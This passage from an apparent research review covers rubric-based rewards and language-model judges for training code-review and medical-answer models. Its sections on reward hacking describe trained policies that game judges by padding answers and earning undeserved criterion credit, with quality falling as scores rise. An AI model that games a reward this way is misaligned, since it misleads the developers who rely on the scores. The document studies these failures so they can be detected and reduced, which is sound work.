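| None, but with tool warnings in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Imitating human comments | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Imitating the teacher | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
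| Teacher, then preference optimization | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The judge scored on a scale from 1 to 5, presumably converted so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, since dividing by 5 can't give a score as low as 0.10. If so, the 3B model that imitated human comments averaged 1.4 out of 5 for comprehensiveness.

Imitation helped when the 3B model imitated the teacher instead. Its comprehensiveness rose by 0.16, two thirds of the total gain from both stages. Preference optimization added the other 0.08 but made the reviews less concise.

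Both effects carried over to languages absent from the training data. After imitating human comments on Python, the 3B model scored 0.12 for comprehensiveness on both Java and JavaScript, down from 0.43 and 0.42 without training. After both teacher stages, the 3B model scored 0.64 and 0.62. The 7B model followed the same pattern, scoring 0.14 and 0.15 after imitating people and 0.67 and 0.65 after the teacher stages. So the models seem to have learned general reviewing habits from each set of targets, more than facts about Python.

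One of those habits may be raising a single point per comment. Most human comments do this, whereas the teacher covered everything in one review. A model that copied reviewers perfectly would score poorly on comprehensiveness even if every comment was excellent. Relevance is a fairer measure, because a comment about one real problem can be entirely relevant, but relevance also fell by more than half.

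The teacher's examples also included written reasoning and tool warnings, which the human comments lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these additions from the effect of review quality. A better comparison would have GPT-4o-mini write one comment per change without the tools, or pay reviewers to write full reviews with the tools.

### One model as teacher, scorer and judge

GPT-4o-mini wrote the targets, provided the scores for the preference pairs and judged the results. A Qwen model could therefore score higher by learning which topics GPT-4o-mini often mentions. If GPT-4o-mini mentions maintainability in most of its reviews, its list of required topics will probably include maintainability too, whether or not a developer would care.

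As a partial check on the GPT-4o-mini judge, human raters scored reviews of about 100 changes, split evenly among the three languages. On the Python changes, the 3B model's reviews averaged 2.79 out of 5 for comprehensiveness without training, 3.56 after it imitated the teacher, and 3.91 after preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini's scores convert to 2.72, 3.36 and 3.68, so they did not exaggerate this gain.

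After preference optimization, GPT-4o-mini gave higher relevance scores to both model sizes in all three languages. But the raters' relevance scores for the 3B model barely changed on Python (3.17 to 3.19) and fell on Java (3.46 to 3.19).

The human study left out the models trained to imitate human comments, so their very low scores come only from GPT-4o-mini. They scored below the untrained model, and a bias toward models trained on GPT-4o-mini's own reviews can't explain that gap, because neither they nor the untrained model had been trained on those reviews. But GPT-4o-mini may still score the fuller style of an untrained chat model higher than a reviewer's terse remark.

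The ratings in the original CRScore study suggest that the drop is real. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, average relevance was 0.48 for GPT-3.5, which had no extra training on review comments, and 0.23 for a model trained on them. The 3B Qwen model's scores were close to these, at 0.45 before it was trained to imitate people and 0.20 after. GPT-3.5 and the trained model in the CRScore study also differed in size and origin, so this is only supporting evidence.

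GPT-4o-mini also rated how accurately the reviews used the tools' warnings. On Python, the 3B model's average rose from 2.26 to 3.38 after it was trained to imitate the teacher, then fell to 2.97 after preference optimization. Accuracy fell at this last stage for both model sizes in all three languages, although it stayed above the untrained level. The paper calls accuracy stable, but a fall in all six cases looks like mild over-optimization. Scores for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance determined the preference pairs, so a review that misreported a warning could still be preferred.

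### Filtering the human comments

A developer who wants to keep training a model on reviewers' comments can start by discarding the worst ones. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) tested this on the full CodeReviewer training set in *Too Noisy To Learn*. As in their audit, a comment was valid only if the reviewer explicitly asked for an improvement to the code.

The researchers tried two language models as filters, and both worked best when given the comment without the code. GPT-3.5 was stricter, removing 89% of the bad comments in the audit sample but also 63% of the valid ones. Llama 3 removed only about half of the bad comments and 15% of the valid ones. They then trained a small model, also named CodeReviewer, on each filtered set and on random subsets of the same size.

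| Training comments | Number | Estimated share valid | BLEU on valid test comments | Information (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 117,739 | 64% | 6.17 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 75% | 6.63 | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 85% | 6.97 | 4.27 | 2.77 |
| Random third | 39,625 | 64% | 6.20 | – | – |

Discarding two thirds of the data at random made no difference, so the gain came from which comments remained. A strict filter can therefore remove many good comments and still improve the model. The smallest set produced the best model, even though GPT-3.5 had removed most of the valid comments.

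For the last two columns, two annotators scored each model's comments on 100 code changes. A high information score required an explicit problem and a concrete suggestion, so "Why do we need to change this?" would score low. The filter selected for nearly the same property, so the result confirms that a model trained on more passing comments writes more of them, as the theory predicts for imitation.

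Liu and colleagues deliberately left logical correctness out of the relevance score because checking it often requires more context than the code change provides. A comment about a nonexistent bug could therefore still get full marks.

The filter's precision also depends on whose standard is used to judge the comments. Centellas-Claros and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same kind of instructions, again without the code, and tested it on their own sample, where people had accepted 52% of the comments. Of the comments GPT-3.5 kept, 76% were acceptable. GPT-4o-mini reached 87% but kept only one in five of the acceptable comments. At that rate, about 14,000 of the 117,739 training comments would remain, and the random-subset result doesn't cover a set that small.

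A model can't learn when to stay silent from filtered data, because every remaining example contains a comment. Centellas-Claros and colleagues suggest letting models decline to comment or ask for more information when the change alone isn't enough. In principle, a rubric reward could encourage this by giving a small positive score for asking to see another file and a negative score for guessing what it contains.

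### Rewriting the comments

Rewriting the data keeps nearly all the tasks that filtering would remove. In 2025, Ben Sghaier and colleagues introduced CuREV, a rewritten version of the CodeReviewer data. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (July 2026) compares CuREV with CuREV+, a more selective version.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored and rewrote the comments. It first removed 5,895 comments with very low relevance, such as "This is gross", which left 170,718. For CuREV, it rewrote all of these to be clearer, shorter and more polite without changing the message. For CuREV+, it rewrote only the 77,824 that were uncivil or had scored poorly for clarity or conciseness. Each time, it was given ten randomly chosen good comments as examples of style.

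The full rewrite made the comments more uniform. In CuREV, 74% of them begin with "consider", compared with 6% in CuREV+. A model trained on CuREV would probably begin most of its comments the same way.

Both versions improved the scores, as expected when the same model rewrites and grades. The paper reports that average clarity rose from 6.89 to about 8.95 in both, while conciseness rose from 7.71 to 8.05 in CuREV and 8.53 in CuREV+. The two starting averages appear to be swapped. Civil comments make up 99% of the original data and average 7.75 for clarity and 6.93 for conciseness, so the overall averages should be close to those figures. If they were swapped, clarity improved by less than the paper reports and conciseness by more. Llama's conciseness scores correlated only weakly with those of two other language models (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.34).

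To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on each of the three versions of 20,000 comments. They also had an untrained copy of that model revise the code after reading each version of a comment.

| Version | BLEU of the trained model's comments | Similarity of the revised code to the developer's (CodeBLEU) | Exact matches with the developer's code |
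|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.71 | 0.36 | 408 |
| CuREV | 11.26 | 0.44 | 445 |
| CuREV+ | 11.05 | 0.49 | 463 |

The BLEU gain is weak evidence because each trained model had to predict comments from its own version of the data, and text from one language model is easier to predict than text from thousands of reviewers. Three quarters of the CuREV references begin with "consider", so a model that always began with that word would match it in those references. The paper acknowledges that this repetition may have inflated CuREV's score.

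The code revision results are more convincing because the target, the developer's real edit, was the same for all three versions. CuREV+ did best even though it left more than half of the comments unchanged, so rewriting good comments may have made them less useful. Exact matches remained rare, at about 2% of the 20,000 changes. This test measures how useful the rewritten references are, but it doesn't measure how useful a model's comments become after training on them.

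The rewriting also added content that the reviewers hadn't provided. One reviewer suggested changing an access setting from "package" to "private" but gave no reason. The CuREV version adds that this would improve "consistency and encapsulation". The share of comments that request a specific action rose from 63% to 90%, which is hard to achieve by improving the wording alone.

Invented reasons can be wrong. If Llama had to turn "why do we need this" and the changed lines into a useful comment, it might write "Consider removing this pause to speed up the test." That comment is clear, brief and polite, but following it would make the test fail more often, because the pause is hiding the timing bug. References like this are partly the rewriting model's own reviews, so training on them is much like imitating the teacher in CRScore++.

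CuREV+ has the opposite weakness because its criteria cover only the form of a comment. "Why was this change made?" passed as a good comment, but it would score zero on a rubric that requires a problem, a reason and a fix. More than half of the data would still conflict with such a rubric.

The size of that untouched portion depends heavily on the cutoff. Comments counted as good if they scored at least 7 out of 10 for both clarity and conciseness, and 54% did. A cutoff of 6 would have accepted 95%, and a cutoff of 8 only 28%.

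### Rewarding a comment for the edit it leads to

Reinforcement learning can also use the human data without training the model to reproduce the reviewer's wording. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward in a system called CoRAL. They used 176,616 review rounds, each with the submitted code, the reviewer's comment and the developer's revised code.

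The researchers first trained CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate the human comments. They then trained it further using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One reward measured how similar the new comment was in meaning to the human one. The other had a second model edit the code as the comment suggested, then compared the result with the developer's actual revision. The researchers tried making that comparison with the second model's prediction loss and with CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for code.

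| Training | Median BLEU against the human comment |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.05 |
| Reward for similar meaning | 7.68 |
| Reward for the edit, by loss | 7.31 |
| Reward for the edit, by CrystalBLEU | 8.67 |

The model's comments most resembled the reviewers' when training rewarded comments that led to the right edit, rather than comments similar to the reviewers'. This may be because a comment must name the right function or variable to produce the right edit, and those names also count toward BLEU. A vaguer paraphrase can satisfy a reward for similar meaning.

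Resemblance to the reviewers' comments doesn't show which reward produced better comments. OpenAI's o3-mini also judged usefulness on 1,000 pairs and preferred the CrystalBLEU version of the edit reward to the imitation-only model in 70% of them, with 5% ties. It agreed with human judgments on 76 of 100 pairs. But o3-mini never compared the two kinds of reward, so we know that the edit reward improved on imitation, but not whether it produced more useful comments than the similarity reward.

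The edit reward handles bare questions better than imitation does. Suppose "why do we need this" led the developer to replace the five-second pause with a signal. A generated comment such as "wait for the writer's signal instead of sleeping" would lead the second model to make a similar edit and earn a high reward, although it shares no words with the question. The human comment affects the reward only through the edit the developer made in response.

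The main limitation of this method is that it rewards only comments about the problem the developer fixed. If the generated comment pointed out a different and more serious bug, the second model would fix that bug and its revision would not match the real one. The comment also doesn't have to give a reason, because the second model can make the change without one. "Replace line 12 with a wait" could score as high as a full explanation that would help the developer avoid repeating the mistake.

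*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends rewards based on running the code wherever possible. For models that write descriptions of code, it recommends rewarding similarity to the reference text, because that is how the field defines success on the task. This advice would be risky for review comments, because so many of the references fail the rubric. The survey also describes a system that rewarded descriptions for helping a search engine find the right code, which is closer to the edit reward.

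The edit that follows a review comment can be run, so a stricter version of CoRAL's reward could run the test many times on a slow machine and give credit only if every run passed. Some code generation systems already make credit depend on tests, adding points for good reasoning only after the program passes.

### Bugs found and false alarms

OpenAI's CriticGPT is now several generations old, but the experiment that tested it is still informative because it compared a reward-trained reviewer with people who had plenty of time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

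To train the critic, a GPT-4 model, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to maximize the predicted rating.

Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in more than 80% of comparisons on code with inserted bugs, and the models caught substantially more of those bugs. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. After reading some of the contractors' critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

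Unlike anyone in the audits of review comments, the people in this comparison set out to write complete reviews, and they still missed many bugs. This fits the explanation that a demanding rubric sets a higher standard than people normally meet. However, these reviewers were outsiders looking at short snippets, not developers reviewing a project they knew, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models.

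The contractors' critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models' did. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, but its rate was still high. A critique that makes more claims is more likely both to catch a given bug and to report a false one.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

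reward model score + m × number of passages criticized

where m sets how much length counts. For example, suppose a critique with one complaint scores 2.0 and a critique with four complaints scores 1.1. At m = 0.2 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the system picks the short critique. At m = 0.4 they are 2.4 and 2.7, so it picks the long one. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people who use the critiques to rate code.

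A rubric's weights determine the same choice. If reporting a real bug earns 1 point and a false alarm loses c points, reporting a suspected bug raises the expected score when the probability that it is real is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the model should report every suspected bug. With c = 1, it should report those it considers more than 50% likely to be real, and with c = 3, only those it considers more than 75% likely. Rewarding comprehensiveness without penalizing false claims, as the preference scores in CRScore++ largely did, encourages a model to report too much.

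False alarms waste developers' time. In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor checked, and in 24% of cases agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic helped people notice faults they had missed, but about three in four of its reports did not reveal a serious problem.

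Contractors working with CriticGPT produced better critiques than either did alone. When they started from the model's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer false alarms, a combination the model alone didn't match at any setting of m. This suggests that having people edit model critiques is a practical way to collect better human references, though reviewers may overlook what the model missed.

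The inserted bugs also mattered for training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to check against. An inserted bug gives the rubric a criterion with a definite answer, and the person who inserted it can write a reference that is certain to identify a real problem.

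## Tests of whether higher rubric scores mean better answers

A rubric reward helps only if the answers it scores higher are better. This is hardest to check when most human references fail, because few human examples score high. Suppose a judge passes eight references out of 100, and careful readers agree that all eight are good. With so few examples, the judge could still be wrong about up to 31% of the references it passes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If no reference passes, the readers have nothing to check. The policy also learns to write answers that score higher than almost anything in the human data. Researchers have therefore tested rubric rewards mostly by having stronger judges re-score the model's own answers.

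### Judges that give undeserved credit

A rubric reward can rise without better answers, either because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric omits something important. Training that raises the score by exploiting either flaw is called *reward hacking*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two flaws in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

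The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own machine-generated rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored the answers but never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B in both subjects.

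Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose about as much as it had for the small model.

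The share could also rise because real improvement slows, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credit. HealthBench, with its physician-written rubrics, is a better test of whether the answers got worse. The medical policy trained under GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a loss of a quarter, which doesn't match its scores. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

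Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these judges. So a judge that looks only slightly worse on ordinary answers can be a much worse source of reward, because training makes the model produce more of the answers that the judge wrongly rewards.

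The undeserved credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but less specific. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. In the running example, the judge might give "wait for a signal instead" full credit on a criterion such as "explains why the pause is a problem and proposes a fix". Splitting that criterion in two should prevent this kind of error, but not the other two kinds.

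### Rubrics that leave things out

Training with a better judge didn't solve the whole problem. On 500 medical questions, the panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities and the answer overall from 1 to 7.

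| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered the share of avoidance criteria they met from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the gain in inclusion added about 13 points to the score out of 100, and the loss in avoidance subtracted 0.2. The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The loss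 of conciseness in CRScore++ was a milder example of the same tradeoff.

The trained model scored lower on factual correctness, but its claims may have been no more likely to be false. Higher rubric scores went with more false claims per answer (a correlation of 0.18), but had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were false (−0.03). The judges scored answers by the number of false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims scores 5 and an answer with 30 claims scores 3. A patient who reads the longer answer would still see more false claims.

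The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions listed the five qualities and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, so in effect they applied a different rubric that valued conciseness. No people compared the two sets of answers, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the same three models reversed their preference when the instructions changed, which is strong evidence that an accurate judge can't make up for a narrow list of criteria.

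The same trained model lost less on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell by 0.24 and its answers became about two thirds longer instead of nearly tripling in length. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to things to avoid, so its rubric scores also conflicted less often with the verdicts of judges who had no rubric. But the model had trained on the other rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show that training on a more balanced rubric would have prevented the losses. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults but didn't test this.

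### Stopping early and varying the rubric

If quality peaks before the reward does, the developer needs a way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to write that way without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

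The panel gave the Qwen model a score of 0.25 on the medical rubrics before any training, and 0.75 when the model was given the rubric. Reinforcement learning under GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The untrained model therefore scored low mostly because it didn't have the criteria, and the same could be true of physicians or reviewers who never saw them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar declines and tried to reduce them by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. The method scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the answers on separate benchmarks.

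With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions peaked at 67.5% according to Claude, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the criteria removed at each step, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The peaks were close, and in medicine they were almost identical (31.2% and 31.5%). A developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge would get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

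In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's flaws a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment that adds known biases to the judge, so researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit them.

### Errors among the best answers

Some of a judge's errors do far more harm than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which ones for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Rank the starting model's answers by the judge's score, with u = 0 for the worst and u = 1 for the best, and let q(u) be the true quality rank of the answer at position u. If training reaches the exact optimum, the chance that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the starting model is

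win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

The factor e^(u/β) weights high-scoring answers far more heavily than low-scoring ones. At β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth by score, and fewer than 1% come from the bottom half. The table applies the formula to a judge that ranks every answer correctly, one that reverses the order of the worse half, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

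| Judge's ranking | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Worse half reversed | 63% | 90% | 98% |
| Better half reversed | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| KL divergence in nats | 0.15 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The KL divergence is the same for all three judges, so it cannot be used to detect a flawed judge. A judge that confuses good answers with excellent ones seems almost as useful as a perfect judge when training is light, but it is hardly better than no judge when training is heavy.

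This is a serious problem when the human references score low. A developer can use those references to confirm that the judge ranks the full comment about the timing bug above "why do we need this". But this doesn't test whether the judge can choose between two full comments, which it has to do for most of the training run.

The theorem assumes that all answers of equal quality get the same score. A rubric that gives extra points for padding violates this assumption, because a padded answer can outscore a short one that is just as good. The formula therefore covers rubrics that rank levels of quality in the wrong order, but not the growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

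A rubric matters most when it has to separate excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues improved theirs by comparing such answers with one another. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the question alone. After a pool of answers from strong models was scored with this rubric, GPT-4.1 compared the top two and added or sharpened criteria to separate them. The process was repeated with the new top two. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had recommended.

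The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger Qwen model of the same size. In the table, "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "excellent" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those in the last row came from several strong models.

| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
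| Imitating excellent answers | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Refined on four varied excellent pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Imitating Gemini's answers beat reinforcement learning with the first rubric on health questions, and also on general questions (35.9% to 31.3%). Good answers to imitate can therefore help more than a rough rubric. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation only with a refined rubric.

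In longer runs with the first rubric or those refined on a single pair, the win rate and professional benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. Refining on several varied pairs delayed the fall until late in training. The refined rubrics were still poor at distinguishing between strong answers. On pairs from the stronger Qwen model, refining on the varied pairs raised agreement with GPT-4.1's preference from 40.3% to 47.9%, though ties count as errors in these figures. On pairs from the weaker model, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

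GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. The researchers used one model for both so that differences in taste between two models wouldn't affect the results, but this means the win rates measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is more independent because physicians wrote those criteria. It is also a rubric score, though, so it may likewise fail to account for length.

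This kind of refinement probably worsens the conflict between a rubric and a dataset whose human references already fail it. The new criteria come from differences between model answers, and each is one more that a human reference can fail.

### A small run that mostly improved style

A rubric score can also rise mainly through its easiest criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with complex instructions, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. Criteria for style, phrasing and format gained most, while some criteria for content and facts didn't clearly improve.

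The researchers scored ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, and 0.795 was the highest score. By a rough estimate from the reported spread, picking the best of ten could produce an apparent gain of about 0.02 by luck. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, the gain was only 0.023, which was not statistically significant. However, the answers on these prompts became a third shorter, so rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. Whether it does may depend on how many criteria reward extra content.

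### Judges that prefer machine-written text

A judge that prefers machine-written text could fail good human references under almost any rubric. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two product descriptions or two paper abstracts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models saw each pair in both orders, and the machine-written abstracts were about as long as the human ones.

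Seven of the eight models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 83% to 95% of the time. Research assistants who had a preference chose them only 30% of the time. The gap was much smaller for abstracts, where the same seven models chose GPT-4's version 70% to 82% of the time and people chose it 65% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts, but better writing can't explain the product results unless the models judge product descriptions better than people do. The human sample was small, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

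In a larger version published in 2025, five models served as both writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data and reports that the models chose machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. The models' estimated extra preference for their own writing was 1.9 points (range −0.8 to 4.6), so they seem to prefer machine-written text in general. Using a judge from a different company than the policy would do little to reduce that general preference.

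Other studies do find that judges favor their own text. According to Żatuchin, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked this self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own news summaries. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in eight recent models, which answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

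Length had an effect of similar size, as doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Models' answers to medical questions are typically two to four times as long as those of the clinicians in WHBench. If the same relationship held for human answers, length alone could lower a clinician's rank by one to three places out of eight. Ansari and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and others, in which judges' preference for machine-written clinical answers depended heavily on length and wording. Some long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

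Rubrics reduce self-preference bias but don't eliminate it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found less of it when judges checked criteria than when they chose between two answers. On HealthBench, after adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel did, and a small Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The bias also appeared with fully objective criteria. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio makes the problem sound worse than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on the code were correct.

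Neither of these self-preference studies included human answers, so they don't measure how many points a rubric judge takes off human text. Even a small deduction could matter near a pass mark. Suppose the references average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 65. A fair judge would pass 31% of them, while a judge that takes five points off human writing would pass 16%.

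Bias in model judges is unlikely to be the main reason that references fail in the best-studied datasets, because people also gave low scores to the XSum references and to many review comments. Model judges don't always favor machine-written text. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, they usually preferred the human summaries, even with self-judgments excluded. Bias is a more serious possibility where only a model did the scoring, as with the Qwen models that imitated human comments in CRScore++.

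If a judge gives all machine-written text the same bonus, the bonus has no effect on GRPO when the policy wrote every answer in the group, because training subtracts the group's mean. The bias does harm when a developer uses the judge to filter human references, measure their pass rate, or score them against the model's answers.

Several controls reduce the bias, but some obvious ones hardly help. In the medical rankings, removing the rubric left self-preference almost unchanged (1.26 places). Showing the judges which model wrote each answer lowered it by only 0.09, so hiding names protects little against it. Showing each pair in both orders is essential, since Żatuchin found that order effects moved individual results by up to 42 points. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by taking a majority vote of five model families, and also by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed.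 However, a mixed panel can't remove a preference that all its members share.

Rewriting both answers in one style targets the shared taste more directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that this helps, and Żatuchin reports that it reduces self-preference by between a third and a half. The rewriting model may also add content, as it did in CuREV. The most direct check is to have people apply the same criteria to a sample of human and machine answers of similar length, without knowing who wrote which. If the model judge fails many more of the human answers than these people do, but not many more of the machine answers, the difference is an estimate of its bias.

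## Experiments that build the rubric from expert work

A developer whose rubric fails good human work can also rewrite the rubric until that work scores well. The developer can derive the criteria from a human answer, or adjust them until expert writing outscores a model's, a method that researchers at Meta published in October 2026. Both methods require human work that deserves the higher score, and most scraped review comments don't.

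### Criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write each rubric from the task's reference answer, and they also tested how much the reference contributed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and scored each version on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
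| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, with a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the rubric writer a reference added 3.9 points, and the resulting rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without references, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. The table also suggests that expert answers are more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy, although HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favors models trained on rubrics.

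Gunjal and colleagues note that the quality of the reference affects the quality of the rubric. In one of their examples, the reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severely acidic blood, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. If that dose were wrong, training would reward the mistake and penalize a correct answer.

A very short reference can fail its own rubric. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference is a single sentence that names ethanol, but the rubric also covers polarity, solubility constants and emulsifiers. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the reference earns 1.9 of 5.3 points, or 0.36.

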